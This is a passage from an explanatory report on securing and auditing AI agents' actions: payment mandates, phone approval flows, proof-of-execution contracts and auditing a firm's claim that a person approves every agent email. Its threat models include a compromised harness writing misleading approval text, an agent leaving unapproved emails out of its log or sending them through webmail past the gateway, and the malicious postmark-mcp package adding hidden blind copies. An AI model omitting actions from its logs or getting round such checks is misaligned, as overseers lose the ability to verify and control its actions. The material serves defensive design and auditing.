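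Now suppose the buyer needs the shoes for a race on Saturday, and the shop will deliver them the following Wednesday. The purchase passes every check. AP2 defines two kinds of limit for a checkout mandate, one on the merchant and one on the items, and neither covers delivery. Developers can define others, such as a latest delivery date, but somebody has to think of the limit before the purchase.

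A malicious web page could exploit the same gap by steering the agent towards the worst choice the mandate allows. AP2 does not rule this out and is designed only to limit the loss.

The loss can also exceed the price of one pair, because an intruder could sign several $199 purchases under the same open mandate. AP2 makes the ordinary software around the model responsible for preventing this, but on a compromised host the intruder controls that software. Credential providers, networks and processors may reject overlapping purchases, but the specification does not require them to.

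A merchant who is unsure whether a purchase fits can return an "unresolved constraint" error, which brings the buyer back to approve the exact purchase. This could help with an ambiguous product but not with a delivery date that nobody mentioned.

### Who drafts the mandate

The agent drafts the mandates that the buyer signs. A compromised host could write a limit of $2,000 instead of $200. If the trusted surface works properly, the buyer can catch this from memory, because they chose the limit.

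The shop's name is harder to check. If the buyer learned it from the agent, they have nothing independent to compare it with, so a convincing imitation of a real shop could pass. Approval on a separate device therefore gives good protection for the parts of the plan that came from the buyer but much less for those that came from the agent.

The wallet also has to display the mandate it will sign. In AP2's sample request, the agent sends the wallet the text for the confirmation screen, which describes a pet rabbit for $150.00, and sends the mandates separately. A compromised agent could leave the text unchanged and put $1,500.00 in the mandates. The specification makes the trusted surface responsible for displaying the mandate's content, so a correct wallet would have to detect the difference or build the screen from the mandates. If the wallet only displayed the text it received, the user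 would be in the same position as the Bybit signers, who relied on a description that did not match the transaction.

### Card networks and spending over time

Mastercard developed a similar scheme with Google called Verifiable Intent. Mastercard describes it as a tamper-resistant record of what the user authorised, aligned with AP2 but usable with other protocols. If the buyer is present, the record confirms that they approved the cart. For purchases made without the buyer present, it gives merchants enough information to decide whether to ask for further confirmation, according to The Paypers, a payments news site.

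Google and Mastercard have contributed AP2 and Verifiable Intent to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards. Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, calls this a pivotal step towards a common foundation. McConvey (2026) reports in *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* that Visa has joined work on making the competing schemes compatible.

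These schemes are easiest to enforce for a single purchase, because a limit over a longer period requires somebody to add up the spending. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* describes a shopper who lets an agent spend $300 a month on groceries. Three purchases may stay within the limit and a fourth may exceed it, even though the card is valid and the shop has done nothing wrong. If the agent uses several shops, none of them can calculate the total from its own sales.

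AP2's budget limit works this way, and whoever checks it must keep a running total. If the agent kept the total on a compromised host, it could not be trusted. The credential provider could keep a total of the payments it handles, but a buyer may use more than one provider.

On 1 September, EMVCo (2026), the technical body that sets standards for card payments, released a draft framework that addresses this problem. It proposes "Intent Services", a shared record of what the consumer authorised that the parties to a payment can consult and update. The record would complement signatures such as those in Verifiable Intent. The consultation closed on 30 September. The draft is a basis for possible specifications, so shops and banks cannot rely on it yet.

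### Approval requests on the user's phone

A different approach is to ask the user at the moment of each action. *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow* (Fernandez, Walter and colleagues, 2021), usually called CIBA, defines a standard way to do this. Its examples include a bank teller who needs to identify a customer and a shopper who approves a payment at a till. The program that requests approval is called the client, and for an agent this could be the harness.

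1. The client sends a request directly to a server called the OpenID provider. The request identifies the user and the access the client wants.
2. The provider returns a reference number and contacts the user's phone.
3. The user proves their identity on the phone and approves or refuses.
4. If the user approves, the client receives an access token, which it can present to other services. Depending on the setup, it asks the provider repeatedly, waits for a notification and then collects the token, or receives the token directly.

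The user's answer reaches the provider without passing through the client. A compromised host therefore cannot fake an approval, provided the phone is sound.

The client can include a "binding message" in its request, which the provider shows on the user's phone. Fernandez and colleagues intended it mainly for matching two screens. For example, a till might display the code 7413, and the shopper would approve only if the phone displayed the same code. The message is optional, should be short, and does not have to describe the action.

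Suppose an intruder controls the harness and requests permission to send email from the principal's account. The intruder writes the binding message, "Send report to your lawyer". The principal has just asked for this and approves. The harness receives a token that permits sending email and uses it to send the report to a stranger. The provider still has a genuine record of the principal's approval.

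Making the message compulsory does not solve this, because the text still arrives in the client's request. ConnectID (2026), an Australian profile of the standard for sharing identity details, has this weakness even though it requires a human-readable statement of purpose in the binding message. The standard also has an optional secret code that the user must supply before the provider will contact the phone. The code can reduce unwanted requests, but malware could read it if the user types it on the compromised host.

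A safer design would have a separate authorization server write the text from the data it will enforce. The harness would submit the action, the recipient's address and the attachment's hash as separate fields. The server would display the address and issue a grant, which is a recorded permission for stated actions and arguments. The mail gateway would accept only an email that matched the grant. The principal would see a stranger's address if the intruder submitted one, and the gateway would refuse the email if the intruder submitted the lawyer's address and changed it later.

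Banks write their confirmation texts from the order they are about to carry out. CIBA allows extra fields in a request, so a designer could add a rule requiring this, but the core standard does not include one. An attached report would still be a weak point, because few people could recognise the right one from its hash.

### Contracts for actions other than payments

Most of an agent's actions are not purchases. Rhodes and Kang (2026), in *Proof of Execution*, propose a more general contract that names the principal, the permitted types of action, the rules that apply and the period of validity. The contract's hash serves as its identifier, so changing the terms creates a different contract. The system works as follows:

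1. A planner, normally a language model, proposes an action under the contract. The system does not trust the planner.
2. A gateway checks the proposal against the contract and signs a decision to allow or deny it.
3. If the gateway allows the action, a component called the effector prepares to carry it out. Only the effector has the credentials to make lasting changes.
4. The effector sends a record of the action to a recorder, which seals it in a hash chain and signs an acknowledgement.
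5. The effector waits for this acknowledgement before it makes the change.
6. Afterwards, a validator checks the whole record and issues a certificate if it passes.

The validator first confirms that the record has a valid format. It then makes five further checks:

- The run began with a signed permission under a contract that was in force.
- Every action with an effect has its own signed permission from the gateway, covering that type of action.
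- Nothing with an effect follows from a denied request.
- The hashes, signatures and order of the entries are correct.
- The recorded inputs and settings match the ones saved for replaying the run.

In one example, an agent has to retrieve two weeks of prices for a share. The gateway lets it fetch market prices. If the agent then tries to buy the share, the gateway denies the request, and the validator rejects any record that shows a purchase after that denial.

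The second check concerns the type of action. A contract that allows "send email" permits an email to a stranger as well as one to the lawyer. To exclude the stranger, the contract's writer must define a narrower permission, such as sending email to one address. Rhodes and Kang's rules support such narrow permissions but do not require them.

As with a sealed log, an action may also be missing from the record. Rhodes and Kang include this risk in their bound on the chance that a valid record hides a violation:

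P ≤ c + ε_tc + ε_dep + ε_clock.

Here c is the negligible chance that someone breaks the signatures or hashes, ε_tc the chance that an effect goes unrecorded, ε_dep the chance that the record omits an input, and ε_clock the chance that the recorder's clock runs backwards. The last three depend on how well the operator runs the system. If an administrator leaves a copy of the mail password on the agent's host, ε_tc could be large, and cryptography would not reduce it.

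Rhodes and Kang tested a prototype with 10,000 attempts to bypass the gateway and 10,000 altered records. The validator rejected all of them and accepted every unaltered record. The researchers note that the design guaranteed this outcome, so the result confirms that the checks work but gives little evidence of how well they would resist a determined attacker. The system added about 2.7 milliseconds per run, which raised the time for a very simple task from 4.1 to 6.8 milliseconds. A batch of fifty parallel actions took only 4.4% longer.

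The prototype ran the gateway, recorder and validator on a single machine. The design gives these components separate keys and credentials but does not require separate computers. If the agent's harness shares the machine, an intruder with administrator rights could take the signing keys. Rhodes and Kang explicitly assume in their guarantee that these keys are safe.

Running the gateway, effector and recorder on a different host from the agent would protect actions on remote services, because the agent's host would not have the credentials for those services. It would do little to protect local files and commands.

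*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) describes a stricter check, in which the agent must supply a mathematical proof that each tool call meets a stated obligation before the call runs. A component called the Airlock writes the statement to be proved, based on the requested tool, its input and the system's state. It runs the call only if the proof is valid, at most once, within a set window and with no other tool call in between. The agent therefore cannot prove an easier statement and then run a different call. CIBA lacks a comparable safeguard because its client can supply the text that the user approves.

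Even a perfect check would not show whether the contract was sensible. Rhodes and Kang acknowledge that a contract authorising harmful actions can produce a harmful run with a valid certificate. If a compromised host drafts the contract, somebody has to review it on another device before it takes effect.

### Exact approval and broad instructions

Approving every action gives the principal the most control but takes time. If an agent made 300 tool calls in an afternoon, checking each for ten seconds would take 50 minutes, and many would be harmless steps such as opening a file. Bank customers often miss a wrong account number in a single transfer, so there is little reason to expect the principal to read the 200th request of the day carefully.

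A broad instruction takes a few seconds to give, but it lets an intruder do anything within its limits. Many consumers seem wary of giving agents such broad authority. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that 56% would let an agent search for and compare products, while 37% would let it authorise payments. Mastercard reports that only one in ten would let an agent complete a purchase autonomously. The two payment figures probably differ because respondents were asked different questions.

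*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, argues for authorizing each action separately instead of trusting the agent in advance. A program can make most of these decisions. The person sets the limits once, and a checker outside the host applies them to every tool call, as the credential provider does with the $200 limit. The person then has to approve only actions that the limits do not clearly cover.

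This works best where a number captures the possible harm. A $200 payment limit does so fairly well if somebody also prevents repeated purchases, but a limit of three emails a day does not, because one email can contain the entire customer database. Surapani and colleagues identify limiting the combined effect of permitted actions as one of the main unsolved problems.

For the report to the lawyer, a reasonable compromise would be for the principal to enter the lawyer's address once, on their own phone, from a letter or business card. The mail gateway could then accept messages to that address automatically and request approval on the phone for any new address. An intruder on the host could no longer send the report to a stranger unnoticed, but could still send the lawyer the wrong file.

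## A firm claims that a person approves every email

A firm that requires human approval for its agent's emails will probably want to tell its clients, and a client may later want proof. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao and colleagues examine the claim that "a person approves every external email". They made up the records for teaching and ran no agent, so the example shows how to reason from records but not how often firms break such promises.

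The firm's agent reads and summarises a folder of documents, and emails documents to one outside lawyer. On 6 March 2026 it emails an attachment to a press address. The agent's log contains a confirmation from its chat window, but the firm's authorization server has no grant for the email.

### Making the claim checkable

The claim as worded leaves open what counts as approval, which period it covers and which records would prove it. Zhao and colleagues call a claim auditable if it specifies four things before anyone looks at the evidence:

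- the policy and its version
- the actions and the period covered
- the records needed, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each one
- the rule for reaching a verdict

They adapted this from ISAE 3000, an international standard that requires auditors to check, before accepting a job, that the criteria are suitable and the evidence is obtainable. They left out sampling and materiality (whether an error is large enough to matter), so a single unapproved email refutes the claim.

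The firm's policy, P-7, requires a grant for every email that carries an attachment outside the firm. The grant must name the recipient and the attachment's hash, and a signed-in person must approve it before the email goes out. One grant can cover several documents for the same recipient. The auditable claim is that the agent complied with version 3 of P-7 whenever it emailed an attachment outside the firm in March.

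This is much narrower than the firm's original statement. For example, the agent could paste an entire document into the body of an email without a grant. A client who had read only the original statement would probably not expect that.

Three records bear on the claim.

| Record | Writer | Who gives it to the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Agent log, signed and hash-chained | The agent | The team that runs the agent |
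| Grant log | The authorization server | The firm's identity team |
| Delivery log, with a hash of each attachment | The mail gateway | The firm's IT department |

The verdict is "contradicted" if the auditor can establish from the records that at least one email covered by the claim broke the policy. To establish that a grant is missing, the auditor needs a grant log that is complete for the relevant period. The verdict is "supported" if the auditor can establish from the records that they include every email covered by the claim and that each one met the policy. Otherwise the verdict is "undecidable", and the auditor names the missing record.

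### Five states of the evidence

In State A, the auditor has only the agent's configuration, which includes an approval step and lets the agent email any domain. The auditor cannot tell whether the March claim is true, because the configuration contains no record of what the agent sent. The auditor does learn that the agent can email far more people than its task requires.

State B adds the records of an email sent on 4 March. The authorization server recorded at 10:02:11 that a user named Alvarez had approved a grant. The agent logged the email at 10:02:14, and the gateway logged its delivery a second later. All three records contain the same recipient and attachment hash, so this email met P-7. The March claim is still undecidable, because the auditor has not matched the month's other deliveries to grants.

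State C concerns the email to the press address, which the gateway delivered. The agent's log contains a confirmation under Alvarez's account but no grant. The server's log has no grant either, and it is complete for the period in which somebody could have approved one. This contradicts the March claim. Alvarez may well have clicked "confirm" and wanted the email to go out, but only the agent's own interface recorded the click, and P-7 requires a grant.

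In State D, the agent's log entry for another email lacks both a grant number and the identifier that would link it to the other records. The firm lost the server's log for that hour while moving its storage. The verdict on this email is undecidable because a grant may have existed. Zhao and colleagues advise auditors to report the lost log as a separate failing.

In State E, the agent's log has a valid signature and hash chain and lists three external emails with attachments. The gateway shows four such emails from the agent's account, and no grant matches the fourth. The verdict on the fourth email is undecidable because the auditor can't tell who sent it. The agent may have sent it without logging it, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the same account, in which case the claim does not cover the email. A gateway record of which program submitted the email could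 settle the question.

None of the five states supports the March claim. To support it, the auditor would need a complete gateway log for March and a matching grant for every logged email that the claim covers.

### Why identical records force "undecidable"

Zhao and colleagues base these verdicts on a formal model with four assumptions:

- The audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, may leave actions out of its log but never records an action it did not take.
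- Independent writers, such as the gateway and the authorization server, accurately record whatever passes through them. The audited party cannot change or forge their records.
- If an independent writer records an approval from a signed-in account, the account's holder gave that approval.
- A complete record contains every event of its kind in the period.

A possible history consists of everything that happened in the period and all the records of it. A rule for reaching verdicts is sound if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when the claim is false.

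Suppose that in history 1 the agent sends two emails, a and b, each with a valid grant. In history 2 it sends a and b and also a third email, c, which has no grant and which it leaves out of its log. The claim is true in history 1 and false in history 2, but the agent's log is the same in both. If L₁ and L₂ are the two logs and V is a rule that reads only the log, then

L₁ = L₂, so V(L₁) = V(L₂).

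The log is identical in both histories, so the rule must give the same verdict in both. "Supported" would be wrong in history 2 and "contradicted" would be wrong in history 1, so a sound rule must return "undecidable". A more skilful auditor could do no better with the same log.

The gateway's log does differ, because it contains email c in history 2. That entry shows that c was sent, but the auditor also needs a complete grant log to show that c lacked approval.

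### Three conditions for support

The same argument gives three conditions that the evidence must meet before an auditor can call the claim supported.

To call the claim "supported", the auditor needs an independent record that would have changed if the agent had sent another unapproved email. Suppose no such record exists, whatever the agent has sent. If the claim is already false, "supported" is wrong. If the claim is true, the agent could have sent an unapproved email and left it out of its log. That would make the claim false, but the auditor would read exactly the same records, so a sound rule cannot return "supported" in either case.

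To support the firm's claim, the approval record must include the email's arguments, such as its recipient. Suppose the authorization server recorded that Alvarez approved "an email" but not who it was addressed to. Alvarez may have approved the email to the press address, or may have approved one to the lawyer and never seen the press address. The records would be the same in both cases, so they cannot support the claim. A record kept only by the agent's interface cannot support it either, because the model rules out invented actions but still allows invented approvals.

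A log that omits an email still passes every check on its signatures, hash chain and outside checkpoints, as the false logs in *Hearsay* passed theirs. Those checks test integrity but not completeness, so they cannot meet the coverage condition.

These conditions are necessary but not sufficient. For instance, a gateway log meets the coverage condition only if the agent cannot send email by another route.

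Contradicting the claim takes much less evidence than supporting it. The claim covers "every" email, so a single unapproved one makes it false. In State C, the gateway shows that the email went out, the agent's log attributes it to the agent, and the complete grant log contains no grant for it. The claim is then false in every history that fits these records, even if the auditor has no information about any other email that month. If the agent sent 400 emails and the auditor has matched 399 of them to grants, the claim is still unsupported until the auditor matches the last one and establishes that the agent sent no others.

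This difference could reward poor record-keeping. If the firm in State C had lost its grant log, the verdict would have been "undecidable" instead of "contradicted". Reporting the loss separately makes it harder to hide, but the firm would still avoid the worse verdict. Zhao and colleagues leave open who should bear the uncertainty when a record is missing. A client could settle this in its contract by treating "undecidable" as a failure to prove the claim.

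### When the assumptions fail

The model assumes that log entries are never invented, but an intruder on a compromised host can invent them. The arguments against support still hold, because a log that can contain inventions as well as gaps is weaker evidence than one that can only have gaps. The contradiction in State C is less secure, because the gateway proves only that an email went out, and the auditor relied on the agent's log to attribute it to the agent. An intruder could have sent the email with another program and added a matching log entry. The firm would still have let a document reach the press without approval, but the auditor could no longer say that the agent sent it.

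The most dangerous failure is a gateway that the agent can bypass. Suppose the agent sends ten approved emails through the gateway and one unapproved email through a webmail site. The agent's log and the gateway's log both list only the ten approved emails, each of which has a grant, so the auditor wrongly accepts the firm's claim. The firm can reduce this risk by blocking other routes for outgoing mail, but that is difficult if the agent needs general web access.

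If people and the agent send from the same account, the auditor may not be able to tell which of them sent an email, as in State E. Separate identities would help. The draft *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) requires each agent to have exactly one identifier, with credentials that prove its control of that identifier. For platforms that run many agents per customer, *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026) proposes identifiers that nobody can later reassign to another agent. However, an intruder who controls the host may be able to use the agent's credentials. The gateway would then show that the email went out under the agent's identity, but not whether the model had requested it.

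The other problem is that the server could record a valid approval that Alvarez never gave. A colleague could use Alvarez's unlocked computer to approve a grant, or malware in Alvarez's browser could do it. Kasselman and colleagues recommend login methods that resist phishing, such as passkeys, but malware can wait until the user has logged in, as it does in attacks on online banking. Approving the grant on a separate device gives better protection.

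The three log writers in the example also belong to the same firm. In the model, the identity team and the IT department count as independent of the team that runs the agent, which is reasonable for an internal audit. A client who distrusts the firm's management has less reason to accept that assumption. An intruder with administrator rights across the firm's network might also be able to alter all three logs. Zhao and colleagues advise buyers to ask who writes each record and whether they or their own auditor can obtain it. For an email, a record held by the recipient or an outside mail provider would be more independent than the firm's own logs.

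### A blind copy in every email

The postmark-mcp package is a real case in which hidden blind copies could make the agent's log wrong about where an email went. The attacker built the package from the code of Postmark's own tool for agents. Semgrep's *So the first malicious MCP server has been found on npm* (2025) dates the security firm Koi's report of the discovery to 25 September 2025, eight days after the malicious version came out.

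Postmark confirmed the hidden copying, but the scale of the theft is much less certain. Koi put the downloads at 1,500 a week and, assuming that 20% were in active use, guessed that about 300 organisations were sending the attacker 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. The Hacker News (2025) reports only 1,643 downloads in total.

The developer uploaded this package only two days before the malicious version, so it does not closely match Koi's description of how a tool can be legitimate for months before it turns malicious. The developer later deleted the package from npm, the public site that distributed it, but this did not remove it from computers where people had already installed it.

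Suppose the firm's agent had used this package. Alvarez approves a grant to email a report to the lawyer, and the model requests exactly that email. The package then adds the attacker's address. Alvarez has made no mistake, the grant is valid, and the model receives an ordinary success message.

The firm's own mail gateway might not have a record of the email, because the package sent mail through Postmark. Koi warns that tools like this can bypass email gateways. The firm would then have to rely on Postmark's record. According to Postmark's *Messages API* documentation, customers can look up the visible and blind-copy recipients of each message.

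| Record | What it would contain | Would it reveal the copy? |
|---|---|---|
| Grant log | The lawyer's address and the report's hash | No |
| Agent log | The lawyer's address and a successful result | No |
| Email the lawyer received | The lawyer's address | No |
| Postmark's message count | One message | No |
| Postmark's recipient list | The lawyer's address and the attacker's | Yes |

Postmark counts an email to several recipients as one message, so an auditor who compared only the number of emails in the agent's log with the number at Postmark would find no discrepancy. An auditor who compared the recipients would find an external address with no grant, which would contradict the firm's claim if the grant log was complete.

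The auditor would need to look fairly soon, because Postmark deletes messages after 45 days by default, though customers can set a period between 7 and 365 days. With the default setting, the earliest stolen emails would have disappeared from the record around 1 November 2025. Postmark also has a data-erasure function, but Postmark's *New MCP Server for AI-Powered Email* says the company leaves it off unless a customer asks for it, so an intruder could not normally use it to remove the evidence. The principal should still retrieve the list from another device, because malware on the host could hide the extra address.

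A person reading the list can discover the theft only after the email has been sent. A sending service that checked every recipient against the grant before delivery could have blocked the blind copy.

### Current rules and draft standards

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically. Zhao and colleagues report that the EU postponed this duty in July 2026. It will apply from 2 December 2027, instead of August 2026, to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028, instead of August 2027, to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

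The firm's document agent may not count as high-risk. Even if it does, Article 12 does not specify which records would settle a claim about approvals or who should write them. A self-written log could therefore satisfy the duty to record events and still leave the March claim impossible to settle. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to understand its limitations and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output. A log of confirmations does not prove that they could do either.

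More detailed standards on AI logging were close to completion in September 2026. Zhao and colleagues list the international standard ISO/IEC 24970 as a final draft and the European standard prEN 18229-1 as awaiting approval. These standards may fill some of the gaps, but Zhao and colleagues could not read either one to check.

The draft on AI documentation from the US standards agency NIST, AI 300-1, covers datasets and models and leaves whole systems to future work. According to Zhao and colleagues, its templates therefore have no field for an approval step, so a developer could complete them without describing what decides whether an email is sent. NIST's draft on evaluation, AI 200-2, warns that benchmarks often measure proxies. Similarly, a good score on a test of whether an agent asks for approval would not establish that a person approved the emails it sent in March.

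The draft by Kasselman and colleagues deals with approval most directly. They work on identity systems at companies including Amazon and OpenAI, and submitted the draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. They write that confirmations in an agent's interface "do not by themselves constitute authorization". The agent must tie each confirmation to a verifiable grant issued by an authorization server. Under this rule, the click recorded in State C would not be enough.

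The draft also requires tamper-evident audit records and lists the minimum they must contain, including the agent's identifier, the action requested, the decision and the time. The list doesn't include arguments such as the recipient, so a log that met this minimum could contain "send email, allowed" for both the lawyer and the press address. The *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, does ask developers to log such arguments, according to Zhao and colleagues.

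None of this guidance is binding. An IETF working group adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues and replaced it in September 2026 with its own version, which is still a work in progress. Companies can follow the guidance voluntarily or require it in contracts.

The draft leaves open how to obtain approval partway through a task. It suggests CIBA, the standard for approval requests on a user's phone, but notes that CIBA does not fit well because the client has to start the request. The minutes of a June 2026 meeting (IETF, 2026) record some debate over whether applications should handle such approvals themselves. In *Assembly Required*, Lombardo, one of the draft's authors, describes the problem as a gap and points to a new proposal for closing it.

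That proposal, Rosomakho, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *OAuth Transaction Authorization Challenge*, has the service that receives a request describe what needs approval. Its own example is a £5,000 payment. Applied to the firm's email, it would work as follows:

1. The agent asks the mail gateway to send the email.
2. The gateway holds the email back and returns a signed challenge that contains the recipient and the attachment's hash.
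3. The agent passes the challenge, unchanged, to a client program, which checks the signature and forwards it to the authorization server.
4. The server asks the right person for approval and issues a token for this email only.
5. The agent tries again, and the gateway sends the email only if it matches the token.

With CIBA, a compromised harness can write a misleading message for the user to approve. Rosomakho and colleagues prevent this by requiring any display to use the signed challenge or information from the service itself. If a service like Postmark issued the challenge, the challenge could include the blind-copy address that postmark-mcp had added, and Alvarez could see it before approving the email. She would have to approve it on a device the intruder does not control.

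The proposal is an early draft by four individuals and will expire on 27 December 2026 unless they renew it. It works only with services that choose to support it. Like receipts signed by a service, it cannot cover actions on the agent's own host.
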